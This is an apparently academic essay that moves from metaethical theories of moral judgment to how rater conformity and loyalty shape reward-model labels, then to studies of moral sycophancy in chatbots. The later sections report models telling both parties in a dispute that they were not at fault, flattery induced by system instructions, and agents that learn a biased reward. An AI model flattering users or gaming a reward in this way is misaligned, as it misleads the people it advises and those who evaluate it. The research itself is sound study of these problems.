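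Moral reasoning also mixes norms with facts, so Gibbard uses pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a system of norms. For example, "If Ben promised to stay in, he was wrong to go out" involves both. Either Ben promised or he didn't, and the norms either forbid going out after such a promise or allow it, which gives four pairs. The conditional rules out the pair in which Ben promised and the norms allow him to go out. Learning that he promised rules out both pairs in which he didn't. In the remaining pair, Ben promised and the norms forbid going out.

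The sets produce the right inferences, but critics ask whether they explain those inferences. In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder presses a difficulty about the word "not". If thinking something wrong consists in disapproving of it, the difficulty appears when we compare three things that might be true of Anna.

| What is true of Anna | The same thing in terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| She doesn't think that lying is wrong | She doesn't disapprove of lying |
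| She thinks that not lying is wrong | She disapproves of not lying |
| She thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |

"Anna disapproves of lying" has only two places for "not", and neither produces the meaning in the bottom row. Lacking disapproval isn't enough, since Anna might never have thought about lying. An expressivist can add a new attitude, tolerance, and say that Anna tolerates lying, but must then explain why nobody can consistently disapprove of lying and tolerate it. Believing that it is raining is inconsistent with believing that it is not raining because both are beliefs and their contents can't both be true. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing, so the expressivist can't use that explanation.

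Schroeder's own repair uses a single attitude, which he calls "being for". To think lying wrong is to be for blaming people who lie, and to think it not wrong is to be for not blaming them. These judgments clash in the familiar way because they are the same attitude toward contradictory objects. But to cover sentences that mix moral and factual claims, the expressivist must also treat ordinary factual beliefs as a kind of being for. Schroeder thinks this and other problems count heavily against expressivism.

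Gibbard has a partial reply. He counts plans as inconsistent when no complete plan for living could include them all, just as beliefs are inconsistent when they could not all be true. On this view, to judge an act permissible is to rule out certain preferences, so the judgment can conflict with a plan that contains them. Pérez Carballo and Santorio report that the main worry is still whether Gibbard can explain what makes two norms inconsistent without stipulating it or arguing in a circle. Expressivists can thus model moral reasoning about as well as their opponents can, but philosophers still dispute whether they are entitled to the model.

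### Which attitude is the moral one?

People disapprove of bad singing and careless goalkeeping without thinking either immoral, so expressivists have to say which attitude a moral verdict expresses. Stevenson separates moral approval from liking by how people react when things go badly. They are disappointed if they merely like the thing, but indignant or shocked if they morally approve of it. Gibbard more precisely chooses resentment and guilt, and at the suggestion of the philosopher Howard Nye adds a guilt-tinged aversion to acts that a person is only considering.

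A theory that explains wrongness through guilt risks being circular. If guilt is the feeling of having done something wrong, the theory explains very little. Gibbard needs another way to identify guilt, perhaps by its typical causes and the behaviour it prompts, such as apology.

In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* (2014), Gunnar Björnsson and Tristram McPherson show that it is easy to find counterexamples to any informative description of the moral attitude. If the description includes feeling guilt, for example, one can imagine a person who never feels guilt but still seems to judge that lying is wrong. They point out that cognitivists face the same difficulty when they try to say which disagreements are genuinely moral. They start instead from typical judgments of wrongness, which combine several states that work together and tend to occur together. Because these judgments serve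 a practical purpose, people also count less typical cases as moral judgments. They count the guiltless person's judgment because it is close enough to the typical case for purposes of agreeing and disagreeing.

Two raters who mark Ben as "wrong" may therefore feel quite different things. One may be indignant on Anna's behalf, while the other may be applying a standard without emotion. If Björnsson and McPherson are right, both have made a moral judgment, but only the indignant rater is in the state that explains why people make such judgments.

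### Truth and error without moral facts

People call moral claims true, admit that they may be mistaken, and say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. In his "quasi-realism", Simon Blackburn tries to justify talking this way while starting from attitudes alone. On this view, saying "It's true that Ben was wrong" is just repeating that Ben was wrong. "Cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is itself a moral claim, which expresses disapproval of cruelty in every situation, including those in which people have come to enjoy it. *Free thinking for expressivists* (Sinclair, 2008) defends this "internal" reading and connects it with the coordinating role of moral judgment. A person whose disapproval lapsed whenever opinion changed would do little to maintain a shared norm.

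Error is harder to explain, because it isn't clear what an attitude could get wrong. Gibbard's answer relies on the conditions under which people trust their own judgment. Suppose two canoes have capsized, and a father can save either his daughter, who was in the far one, or two children of strangers, who are nearby. It is a psychological question what an observer would judge if fully informed, alert and dispassionate. But calling those conditions ideal means planning to trust whatever one would judge in them. An observer who finds that he would favor saving the daughter under ideal conditions can therefore conclude that the father ought to save her, and can admit that he was wrong if he thought otherwise before.

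On this view, "I may be wrong about Ben" means that a better-informed or calmer judgment might come out differently. Andy Egan, in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007), objects that this leaves no room for a deeper mistake. If a person's conviction would survive every change they regard as an improvement, they can't make sense of its being false, though they can easily think that someone else's equally stable conviction is false. Some quasi-realists still concede much to realists. *Higher Order Expressivism*, a thesis that defends the view, accepts "moral facts that we can discover". The more expressivists speak like realists, the harder it is to use people's moral talk to distinguish the two views.

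### Do people think moral claims are objective?

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested whether people treat moral statements as objective. They gave participants statements of scientific fact, morality, social convention and taste, told them that somebody disagreed, and asked whether one of the two people must be mistaken or both could be right. On the whole, participants treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and much more objective than statements of convention or taste. Their answers also varied by moral issue. They were more likely to say there was a correct answer about robbery than about abortion, even though most people consider abortion a serious matter.

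Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright suspected earlier questions didn't always measure what researchers intended. A participant who answered "both could be right" might have been expressing tolerance, or doubt about the details of a case. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they redesigned the task, and most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's. Changing the method apparently reversed the overall finding, so neither study gives much support to a confident claim about what ordinary people think.

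The answers also shift with the kind of conversation people are having. *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity* (Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, 2017) compared people who argued about a contentious topic to win with people who argued to learn. Those who argued to win were more inclined to think that the question had an objectively correct answer. This is roughly what Stevenson's view predicts, since claiming that there is one correct answer is a good way to press an opponent. But the competition might also have made people more confident in their position, and confident people may find objectivity more plausible.

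Moral demands feel external in a way that tastes don't. Someone who abhors the Nazis thinks everybody should, whereas someone who dislikes an ice cream flavour doesn't mind if others enjoy it. In *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis* (2018), Kyle Stanford proposes that this feeling protects people who cooperate. A person who experiences a norm as binding on everyone will follow it and expect potential partners to follow it too, which makes that person harder to exploit. If Stanford is right, people would experience moral demands as external whether or not anything external existed.

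None of these studies can settle what moral words mean. Fluent speakers often can't state the rules of their own grammar, and they may be no better at describing how they use "wrong". Quasi-realists also expect people to talk as if there were moral facts, so finding that they do is no evidence against quasi-realism. The data are more of a problem for the argument that moral words must refer to objective facts because everybody assumes they do. Brokensha similarly thinks that research into moral emotions can't favour cognitivism over its rival. She thinks philosophers should presume, until someone shows otherwise, that some moral judgments are beliefs and others are more like desires. The judgments collected from a pool of raters could well include both kinds.

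### What a verdict on Ben puts across

Suppose a Reddit commenter writes that Ben was wrong. If expressivists are right, the commenter disapproves of what Ben did and accepts a norm that forbids it. Under that norm, Anna's resentment and some guilt on Ben's part are warranted, and the norm would also apply to Anna if she did the same. By posting, the commenter is also asking readers to see the matter the same way.

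A rater who compares two answers in private has nobody to persuade, unless the rater hopes to influence the model. Stevenson distinguishes the meaning of a word from its use on a particular occasion. The word "wrong" tends to stir disapproval whoever reads it, but whether someone is using it to change other people's minds depends on the circumstances. So the private rater and the commenter can mean the same thing by "wrong" even though only the commenter is trying to win agreement.

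Some raters may be reporting what other people disapprove of rather than expressing their own disapproval. Ayer points out that "wrong" can also describe what a particular society finds repugnant, and a sentence that uses it this way is an ordinary factual claim about that society. Workers use the word in roughly this way when they follow an instruction to answer as a typical person would. They could mark Ben as wrong, and be correct about typical opinion, while privately thinking he was right to take the shift.

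The wording of the answers also matters. In Ayer's account, "It is your duty to tell the truth" expresses a firm command, "You ought to tell the truth" a milder one, and "It is good to tell the truth" little more than a suggestion. A rater choosing between "Ben has a duty to apologise" and "It would be good of Ben to apologise" may disapprove of Ben equally whichever they pick, and may only be deciding how hard to push him.

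## What would a model learn from labels that coordinate sides?

A rater may judge against Ben because of their own concerns, a guess about what others will say, or a tie to Anna, and the labels used to train a reward model don't record which. A small mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate when this matters. It treats each verdict as a choice between condemning an act and excusing it.

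Suppose a rater condemns an act with probability

P(condemn) = s(v + b(2m-1) + g)

- v is the rater's own concern about the act, a value in the working sense. A positive v favours condemning the act, and a negative v favours excusing it.
- m is the share of other raters whom the rater expects to condemn the act. The term 2m-1 runs from -1, if the rater expects nobody to condemn it, to 1, if the rater expects everybody to.
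- b is the strength of the pull to agree with the others.
- g is the rater's tie to one of the parties. In the flatmates' dispute it is positive for Anna's friends and negative for Ben's.

The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1+exp(-x)), turns any number into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a rater has no concern and no ties and expects everyone else to condemn Ben, the rater condemns him 73% of the time when b is 1, 88% when b is 2 and 98% when b is 4.

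The formula adapts an economic model from William Brock and Steven Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (2001). In their model, an option's appeal to a person depends partly on how many others they expect to choose it.

### Two conventions from one set of concerns

Assume that no rater has a tie to either party, so g = 0, and that all raters have the same v and the same b. Assume also that their expectations are correct. The share who condemn the act must then equal the share that each of them expected:

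m = s(v + b(2m-1))

If raters don't care about the act at all, v is 0 and m = 50% is always a solution. Near 50%, each percentage point added to the share expected to condemn raises the share who actually condemn by b/2 points, and the effect weakens further from 50%. When b is at most 2, the actual share rises by less than the expected share, so 50% is the only solution. When b is larger, the actual share at first rises faster than the expected share and then levels off, which creates one more solution above 50% and one below. With b = 4, these are 98% and 2%. Raters who are indifferent to an act could therefore condemn it almost unanimously or almost never.

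Now suppose every rater mildly favours Ben, perhaps because he needed the money, so v = -0.5. Without any pull to agree, 38% would condemn him.

| Pull to agree (b) | Share who condemn Ben when v = -0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 1% or 96% |

Up to b = 3, the verdict is in the same direction as the raters' own concerns but exaggerates them more as b rises. At b = 4, a second outcome becomes possible, in which 96% of raters condemn an act that each of them mildly favours.

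The equation has a third solution at about 63%, but it is unstable. If raters begin by expecting 70% to condemn Ben, 75% do. If they then expect 75%, 82% do, and the share climbs to 96%. If they begin by expecting 58%, the share falls to 53%, then 45%, then 28%, and ends at about 1%. Volpe (2026) calls such a solution a tipping point in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, which extends Brock and Durlauf's model.

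So the same people with the same concerns can produce opposite labels, depending on what they first expected of one another. The label shows which convention they settled on. It also sets a loose limit on v, because strong enough private opposition breaks a convention. With b = 4 and v = -1, 90% of raters still condemn Ben, although only 27% would do so on their own. If v drops to -1.1, the condemning convention collapses and fewer than 1% condemn him.

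### What the reward model recovers

Suppose raters choose between the answers "Ben was wrong" and "Ben did nothing wrong". If 96% choose the first, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is 3.18. Under the other convention, the gap is -4.40. The raters' own concern is -0.5 under both conventions.

A reward model fitted without b, m or g recovers the whole sum inside the brackets, v + b(2m-1) + g, because nothing in the data separates its parts. Very different groups of raters can produce the same sum.

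| Own concern (v) | Pull to agree (b) | Share who condemn | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.18 | 0 | 96% | 3.18 |
| 1.34 | 2 | 96% | 3.18 |
| -0.5 | 4 | 96% | 3.18 |

In the top row, raters strongly disapprove of what Ben did and ignore one another. In the bottom row, they would rather excuse him. Someone who knew that b was 4 could subtract the pull, about 3.68, and get back to -0.5, but b isn't in the data either.

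Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. A sample of 100 would estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points and a sample of 10,000 to within about 0.4, but both estimates would centre on 96%. Testing the reward model on new raters from the same pool wouldn't expose the problem, because the model would predict their verdicts correctly 96% of the time.

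Economists have met the same difficulty with purchases. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) studied households in rural Kenya that could buy mosquito nets. A household might be more likely to buy a net when its neighbours do because it likes to fit in, or because it fears that their nets will drive mosquitoes its way. Both reasons produce the same purchases. But if a subsidy leads more neighbours to buy, a household without a net is worse off under the second reason and may lose nothing under the first. The paper shows that data good enough to predict what people will choose can be insufficient to work out how a policy affects their welfare.

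Comparing many acts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Volpe's model, an unobserved factor can affect everyone in a group, as a good teacher affects a whole class. Without further assumptions, people's choices then show how types of people differ in their response to others, but not how strong any type's response is. A shared concern about an act has much the same effect as the teacher. Verdicts on many acts might therefore show that younger raters follow the crowd more than older ones do, but not how much either group follows it. We could measure the strength of the response if observed features fully accounted for the shared factor. For verdicts, we would have to know in advance what determines v, such as the size of the harm, which is close to what the feedback was supposed to reveal.

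### What each account predicts

If side-taking theory is right, b is large wherever a split among onlookers would be damaging, and ties to the parties matter little. The reward model would learn which acts raters expect one another to condemn. It could generalize well to new cases, because a shared rule links raters' expectations to the description of the act. Its scores would jump at the edge of a rule, where a slight change in the act changes what everyone expects.

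The rulebook would also distort how much raters appear to disagree. If two communities of equal size both have v = -0.5 and b = 4, but one condemns the act and the other excuses it, their pooled labels show 49% condemnation. This looks like deep moral disagreement, although everyone has the same concerns. If instead half the raters in a single community have v = -0.5, the other half have v = 0.5, and all share the condemning convention, 96% of the first half and 99% of the second condemn the act, so a real difference almost disappears. A filter that requires 95% agreement, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues applied to Reddit posts for ETHICS, would keep the second set of labels and discard the first.

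Under alliance theory, a rater's judgment depends mostly on g. Suppose that raters have no concern about the act and no pull to agree, but that 70 in 100 have a tie of strength 2 to Anna's side and 30 have an equal tie to Ben's. Then 88% of Anna's allies and 12% of Ben's would condemn Ben, which is 65% of all raters. The reward model would score Ben's act as mildly wrong, with a score gap of 0.63, although no rater holds a mild view. If Anna had broken the promise instead, only 35% would condemn her. A reward model could learn this difference whenever the story mentions something that identifies each party's side, such as how they vote. If each side had the same number of allies among the raters, 50% would condemn Ben, the same as in a pool of raters who didn't care.

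Allies may also copy one another. In Volpe's model, people can conform to some groups and distance themselves from others, so two camps can settle on opposite verdicts and keep each other from changing them. In data from Tennessee primary schools, boys and girls conformed much more to classmates of their own gender. The children weren't making moral verdicts, but the data show that a single b for everyone may be too simple.

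Reputation also pushes raters towards whatever their audience approves of, usually more strongly in public. If v = 0.5 and b rises from 1 for a private rating to 4 on a forum where everyone already expects condemnation, the share who condemn rises from 72% to 99%. A reward model fitted to the forum's votes would score the act as far more serious than one fitted to the private ratings. When raters compare two answers that both blame Ben, reputation may instead lead them to favour the one that sounds more principled. The reward model would then learn which way of condemning people makes the speaker look good.

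The cooperation account is the most favourable to developers, because under it v itself should reflect terms that benefit everyone involved, or that people believe do. Even then, comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that this information makes 80 users worse off by 1 point each and 20 users better off by 10 points each. The group gains 120 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against the information. The reward model would learn to favour answers that leave it out, and so miss a term that a cooperative bargain should contain.

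Expressivism changes what v is, but doesn't by itself imply a large b or g. If a verdict expresses acceptance of a norm, a reward model fitted to independent verdicts learns which norms the raters accept, and how widely. More raters improve that estimate, but don't make it an estimate of any further moral fact. In Stevenson's version, verdicts can also change other people's attitudes. When they do, v moves towards the majority's view, and a later survey would find sincere concern in people who had once felt only a pull to agree.

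### Hidden context, biased majorities and mistaken beliefs

The tie g is hidden context because it isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still ranks answers by their average utility to raters if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. Loyalty doesn't meet this condition, because a friend of Anna's favours "Ben was wrong" and disfavours "Anna was wrong" for the same reason, so the two variations are linked. The theorem also doesn't rule out the influence of a shared convention, which shifts every rater in the same direction and becomes part of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always identify average utility.

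Their remedy is to fit a range of scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something unseen is affecting the choices. In one test, they trained models on raters' choices of the more helpful answer, on choices of the more harmless one, and on a mix of both. The answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores in the separate sets, but only 53% in the mixed set. This method could probably flag a verdict that divides Anna's allies from Ben's. It would be much less likely to flag a convention that 96% of raters follow, because raters hardly disagree about it.

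Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when most evaluators share a bias. In their model, each evaluator's mark is the sum of the true reward, a systematic bias and random noise. In one simulation, agents moved around a grid where 80% of the evaluators gave high marks to a worthless "candy" square. The agents learned to seek the candy whether they followed the average mark or the median.

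In a related test, Dawid-Skene, a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from agreement with the others, also failed when 60% of the evaluators were biased, though it worked well when 20% were. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that when the marks favour the wrong action, an algorithm that scores well on those marks keeps losing true reward at a steady rate, however long it trains.

They assume the bias and don't explain where it comes from. The term b(2m-1) in the label model is one possible source. They audit evaluators against a few facts that the agent can check, such as that lava is dangerous, and trust those who pass. This recovered the right behaviour when 80% of the evaluators were biased, but not when all of them were. The label model makes their problem harder because all raters feel the pull to agree, and an argument about a missed plumber offers no obvious fact that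 the agent could check.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models raters' choices as depending partly on their beliefs about how capable the AI agent is, not about what other raters will say. For example, a rater who thinks a self-driving car handles well may prefer a clip of it taking a short route along a cliff. If the car is actually clumsy, training on that preference could send it over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues prove that a single mistaken belief of size d lowers the trained agent's expected reward by at most d/(1-γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10d. The proof assumes a simple setting in which raters make no random errors.

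They also ran an experiment on people. Some watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw neither video. All then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash made more cautious choices than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the comparison used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result is direct evidence that an unrecorded belief can change the preferences a reward model learns from.

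For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal rater has accurate beliefs about the agent, so showing raters how it really behaves should improve the labels. In the label model, the relevant beliefs are about other raters. Those beliefs are already correct and their accuracy sustains the convention, so there is no error to fix.

### Is the pull to agree strong enough to matter?

A contractor who compares answers alone will probably never meet the other raters, and so has no friends to lose or fights to avoid. b could therefore be close to 0, and the reward model would then recover something close to v. This objection is serious because the two-convention result holds only if b is above 2, and researchers don't seem to have measured b among paid, anonymous raters.

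One reason to doubt that it is 0 is that companies check raters' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes monitoring by experts as the industry's main form of quality control for preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that Ouyang and colleagues "soft" rejected applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. For a rater who wants to keep the work, m becomes the chance that the checker would condemn the act, so the pull is towards the company's view rather than the crowd's.

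The company may want labels that are pulled towards its designers' view. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgments, raters who provide independent evidence, and raters who have some authority of their own because they represent the public. The pull helps with the first role and undermines the other two. Its strength also varies between projects. The AI company Anthropic didn't select raters by agreement in its 2022 work, although it banned a few whose data were very poor.

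Instructions can have a similar effect. For example, the question "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks raters for m, not v. Vaguer instructions leave raters to decide what to report. Coyne suggests that some will report company policy, others community standards and others their own view, and that this may partly explain why raters often disagree.

The pull also matters more when v is weak. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer such questions without having a settled view. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of these pairs in one dataset and 37% in another. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed mainly in wording.

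In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results show that a label can fail to report a value without coordinating anything, but they aren't evidence of a pull to agree. A consistency check wouldn't detect such a pull either, because a rater who follows a stable convention gives the same answer every time.

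A pull that is too weak to create two conventions can still distort scores. When raters are nearly evenly divided, it multiplies their lean by about 1/(1-b/2), so b = 1 doubles the lean and b = 1.5 quadruples it. If b were the same for every act, the reward model would still rank acts in the right order, but the pull is probably stronger for some acts than for others. If raters judge one act with v = 0.8 and no pull, and another with v = 0.4 and b = 1.5, they condemn the first 69% of the time and the second 77%, although they care half as much about the second.

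To measure b, researchers would have to change what raters expect while keeping the act the same. *Online Moral Conformity* reports an experiment of this kind. Each participant joined a video meeting with four actors who posed as fellow participants and gave unpopular answers to moral dilemmas. The participant answered last. A control group answered without the others present. But everyone's camera was on, so the experiment measures conformity under close observation, which is nearly the opposite of a contractor's situation.

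Researchers could randomly assign contractors to see early tallies in which either 20% or 80% of people had condemned an act. The pull then differs by 1.2b between the two groups. If 45% of the first group and 55% of the second condemn the act, b is about 0.33. For b to exceed 2 when raters have no lean of their own, the share who condemn it would have to rise from about 23% to more than 77%. The Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which seeing the crowd's split affected roughly one extra judgment in ten, suggests a much weaker pull. But its participants had already given an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it. On present evidence, a pull to agree seems more likely to exaggerate or reorder private ratings than to reverse them. That conclusion may not hold for public votes, where raters can see one another's verdicts and expect replies.

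Even a good estimate of b wouldn't show why raters follow one another. *Moral conformity in a digital world* repeats a distinction from the 1950s between conforming to win approval and conforming because other people seem to know better. If raters want approval, the pull adds no information about Ben's conduct to the label. If they think others know better, they treat the majority's opinion as evidence, and removing the pull might discard part of their considered judgment. An experiment could separate the two motives by varying whether anyone else will see the rater's answer, and whether the earlier raters had read the whole story or only a summary. A further step, which Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend for their own problem, is to ask people directly what they believe. For moral feedback, this would mean recording each rater's forecast of the other verdicts alongside the rater's own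 verdict.

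## Do trained models judge the act or side with the person asking?

Identity swaps are hard to run on people, who remember the first version of a story, but researchers can run them on a chatbot thousands of times. A chatbot that takes sides would most obviously side with the user. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to tell their friends about Ben, and Ben separately asks the same chatbot whether he was wrong to take the shift. If the chatbot applies a rule about promises, it should favour the same flatmate both times. If it is prone to moral sycophancy, the tendency to judge that whoever is asking is in the right, it would tell each of them that they did nothing wrong.

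### One dispute, two tellings

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,591 pairs of this kind in *ELEPHANT*. They started with r/AmItheAsshole posts in which the crowd had judged the poster not at fault, and used a language model to select those in which the other person was clearly in the wrong. GPT-4o then retold each story from that person's point of view, so the second telling is not the person's own account. The researchers instructed 11 models to reply only "YTA" (the poster is at fault) or "NTA" (the poster is not). A pair counts as moral sycophancy if the model replies NTA to both tellings.

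On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs, though the full breakdown of their replies is more informative. The tests ran from March to September 2025, so even the newest model, GPT-5, is now old. The others included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, and smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

| Model | Cleared both | Backed the party the crowd backed | Backed the other party | Blamed both | No usable verdict |
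|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 48% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 73% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 56% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 41% | 16% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 27% | 3% | 4% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and Claude scored equally low for different reasons. Gemini often blamed whoever was asking. Claude failed to give a usable verdict on about half of the pairs and cleared both parties in 31% of the rest. GPT-5 was the most consistent of the 11 models, and when it chose a side, it nearly always chose the same side as the crowd.

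Qwen always cleared the party the crowd had blamed, but it cleared the original poster in only 62% of pairs. Siding with the asker can't explain that gap, because each party was the asker in one telling. More likely, something in GPT-4o's retellings makes the wrongdoer sound innocent.

### Is it loyalty?

A model that clears both parties resembles a friend who backs Anna when she complains and Ben when he does. But several other causes would produce the same score.

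One problem is that the test forces a choice between two labels. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give an example of a dispute told from both sides. In one version, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks about going out. A sensible person might think that the mother was entitled to an evening off and that her child was entitled to be annoyed. Reddit users can say that nobody is at fault, but the test doesn't allow that answer. This should matter less in ELEPHANT than in ordinary disputes, since the researchers tried to keep only stories with a clear wrongdoer.

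The retold stories are a larger problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), an audit done for a five-week AI safety course, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The instruction that Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o may have added to the errors. As printed, it replaces the question "Am I the asshole?" with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" The published examples mostly ask whether the narrator was wrong, as the test requires. But if a retelling followed the instruction literally, a reply of NTA would clear the original poster a second time, and the test would count a consistent verdict as sycophancy.

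Even a faithful account is one-sided because each party leaves things out, so a reader who trusts both accounts could reasonably clear both parties. Cheng and colleagues write that people would endorse only one side of such a conflict, but they don't report human verdicts on the retold posts. If separate groups of readers independently cleared each narrator 72% of the time, the forum's overall rate in 2022 and 2023, they would clear both parties in 52% of disputes. Readers would probably clear both less often when one party is clearly wrong, but we can't assume they would never do so.

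Rewriting the posts in the third person helps to separate loyalty to the user from trust in the story. Cheng and colleagues changed "I" to "someone", which kept the one-sided account but meant the user was no longer a party to the dispute. If the models had been protecting the user, this change should have made them clear both sides less often. Instead, the average rate rose from 48% to 54%, with increases in eight of the 11 models. GPT-5's rate rose from 22% to 36%.

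The third-person rewrite had a different effect on longer answers. When models could reply freely to the original versions, they emotionally validated both parties in 60% of pairs, with phrases such as "it's understandable that you feel upset". After the rewrite, this fell to 33%. So the sympathy does seem to be directed at the user, while the verdict depends more on whose version of events the model has read. But sympathy can be ordinary politeness, and a model can sympathize with users and still find them at fault.

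The third-person test is inconclusive because models often still addressed "you" in their longer answers, so they may have treated the user as the person in the story. A cleaner test would put both parties' accounts in one message and vary only which of them is asking. The verdict would then change if the model was siding with the asker, but not if it had only been relying on the asker's account.

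Some of the inconsistency may arise because the models have no stable standard to apply. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model to favour one value at a time, using a few hundred everyday dilemmas for each. The share of cases in which the model cleared both sides fell from 69% to 23% when the value was responsibility, but only to 59% when it was honesty. Deliberation may help too. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, cleared both sides in 49% of cases, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

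### Instructions and apps

The same model can clear both sides rarely or often, depending on instructions the user never sees. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the 1,591 pairs through GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of background instructions.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Cleared both parties |
|---|---|
| Judge claims on their merits, and hold a position unless given a good reason to change it | 19% |
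| None | 25% |
| Be supportive and raise concerns gently | 41% |
| Put agreement and validation first | 63% |

Because the pairs are flawed, the 19% rate under the strictest instructions may be close to the lowest this test can measure for the model. If so, the model added little sycophancy of its own without instructions, and a company that asked for a supportive manner would be responsible for much more. But the supportive instructions mixed warmth with agreement, so either could have caused the increase.

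Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants gave the strictest version an average of 3.7 for respect and 3.8 for satisfaction. The version without instructions scored 4.4 for satisfaction, and the two more agreeable versions did not score significantly better than that. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from the strictest version, which was the least likely to clear both sides. However, models may not have become sycophantic this way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the tendency was already present in three open models before preference training.

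Companies add their own instructions to the apps that most people use. Researchers usually send their questions through an API, an interface meant for programs. Klem and Peters compared the two on 1,000 of ELEPHANT's pairs, using ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first three cleared both parties more often in the app, ChatGPT by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek cleared both parties less often in the app, 43% of the time compared with 82% through the API.

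These gaps are too large and stable to be chance. Klem and Peters asked the apps every question three times, and in 91% of cases all three attempts led to the same classification. They also found that adjusting for how positive or negative a post sounded changed the estimated effect of the app by at most about 1%. This adjustment doesn't show how a model would respond to a visibly upset user, because the researchers didn't vary the emotion while keeping the dispute the same.

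Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's consistency in the app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but this doesn't easily explain the 82% rate measured through the same company's API. A simpler explanation is that the app uses different background instructions or processes questions differently, though outsiders can't inspect either. Whatever the cause, a rate measured through an API is weak evidence of the advice that Anna and Ben would get on their phones.

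### What the model infers about the user

In ELEPHANT the user has a stake in the dispute. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) removed the dispute and varied only the user's profession. Each of its 12,000 conversations began with four messages in which the user named a job once and then talked through ordinary professional reasoning. None of these messages expressed a moral opinion or mentioned the act to be judged. The user then asked for a quick rating, from 0 to 100, of how wrong one act was. The study used 20 professions and ten acts, such as killing, cheating and breaking a promise. It repeated every combination 30 times on each of two small models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered without reasoning first.

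GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36 points depending on the user's profession, and Gemini's varied by up to 22. Gemini's average rating for killing was 99.5, which left much less room for variation. With some users, including judges and debt collectors, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

The shifts tended to match the user's job. Breaking the law seemed worse when the user was a repossession agent and less bad when the user was a community organiser. GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly for a casino pit boss, whose work includes catching cheats. This could be taking the user's side, since a casino gains when people condemn cheating. The model may instead be predicting what such a person would say, much as a rater might guess the majority's answer. It may also be filling in details that a vague question leaves out. "Breaking the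 law" could suggest an unauthorised protest after a conversation with a community organiser, and hiding a car from its lender after one with a repossession agent. A fully described act, such as Ben's broken promise, would leave less to fill in.

The study has no neutral user to compare with. In pilot tests, even a generic conversation led the models to attribute some profession to the user. So the results show that ratings differ between professions, but not which professions changed the model's rating from its usual one, or whether the model has a usual rating.

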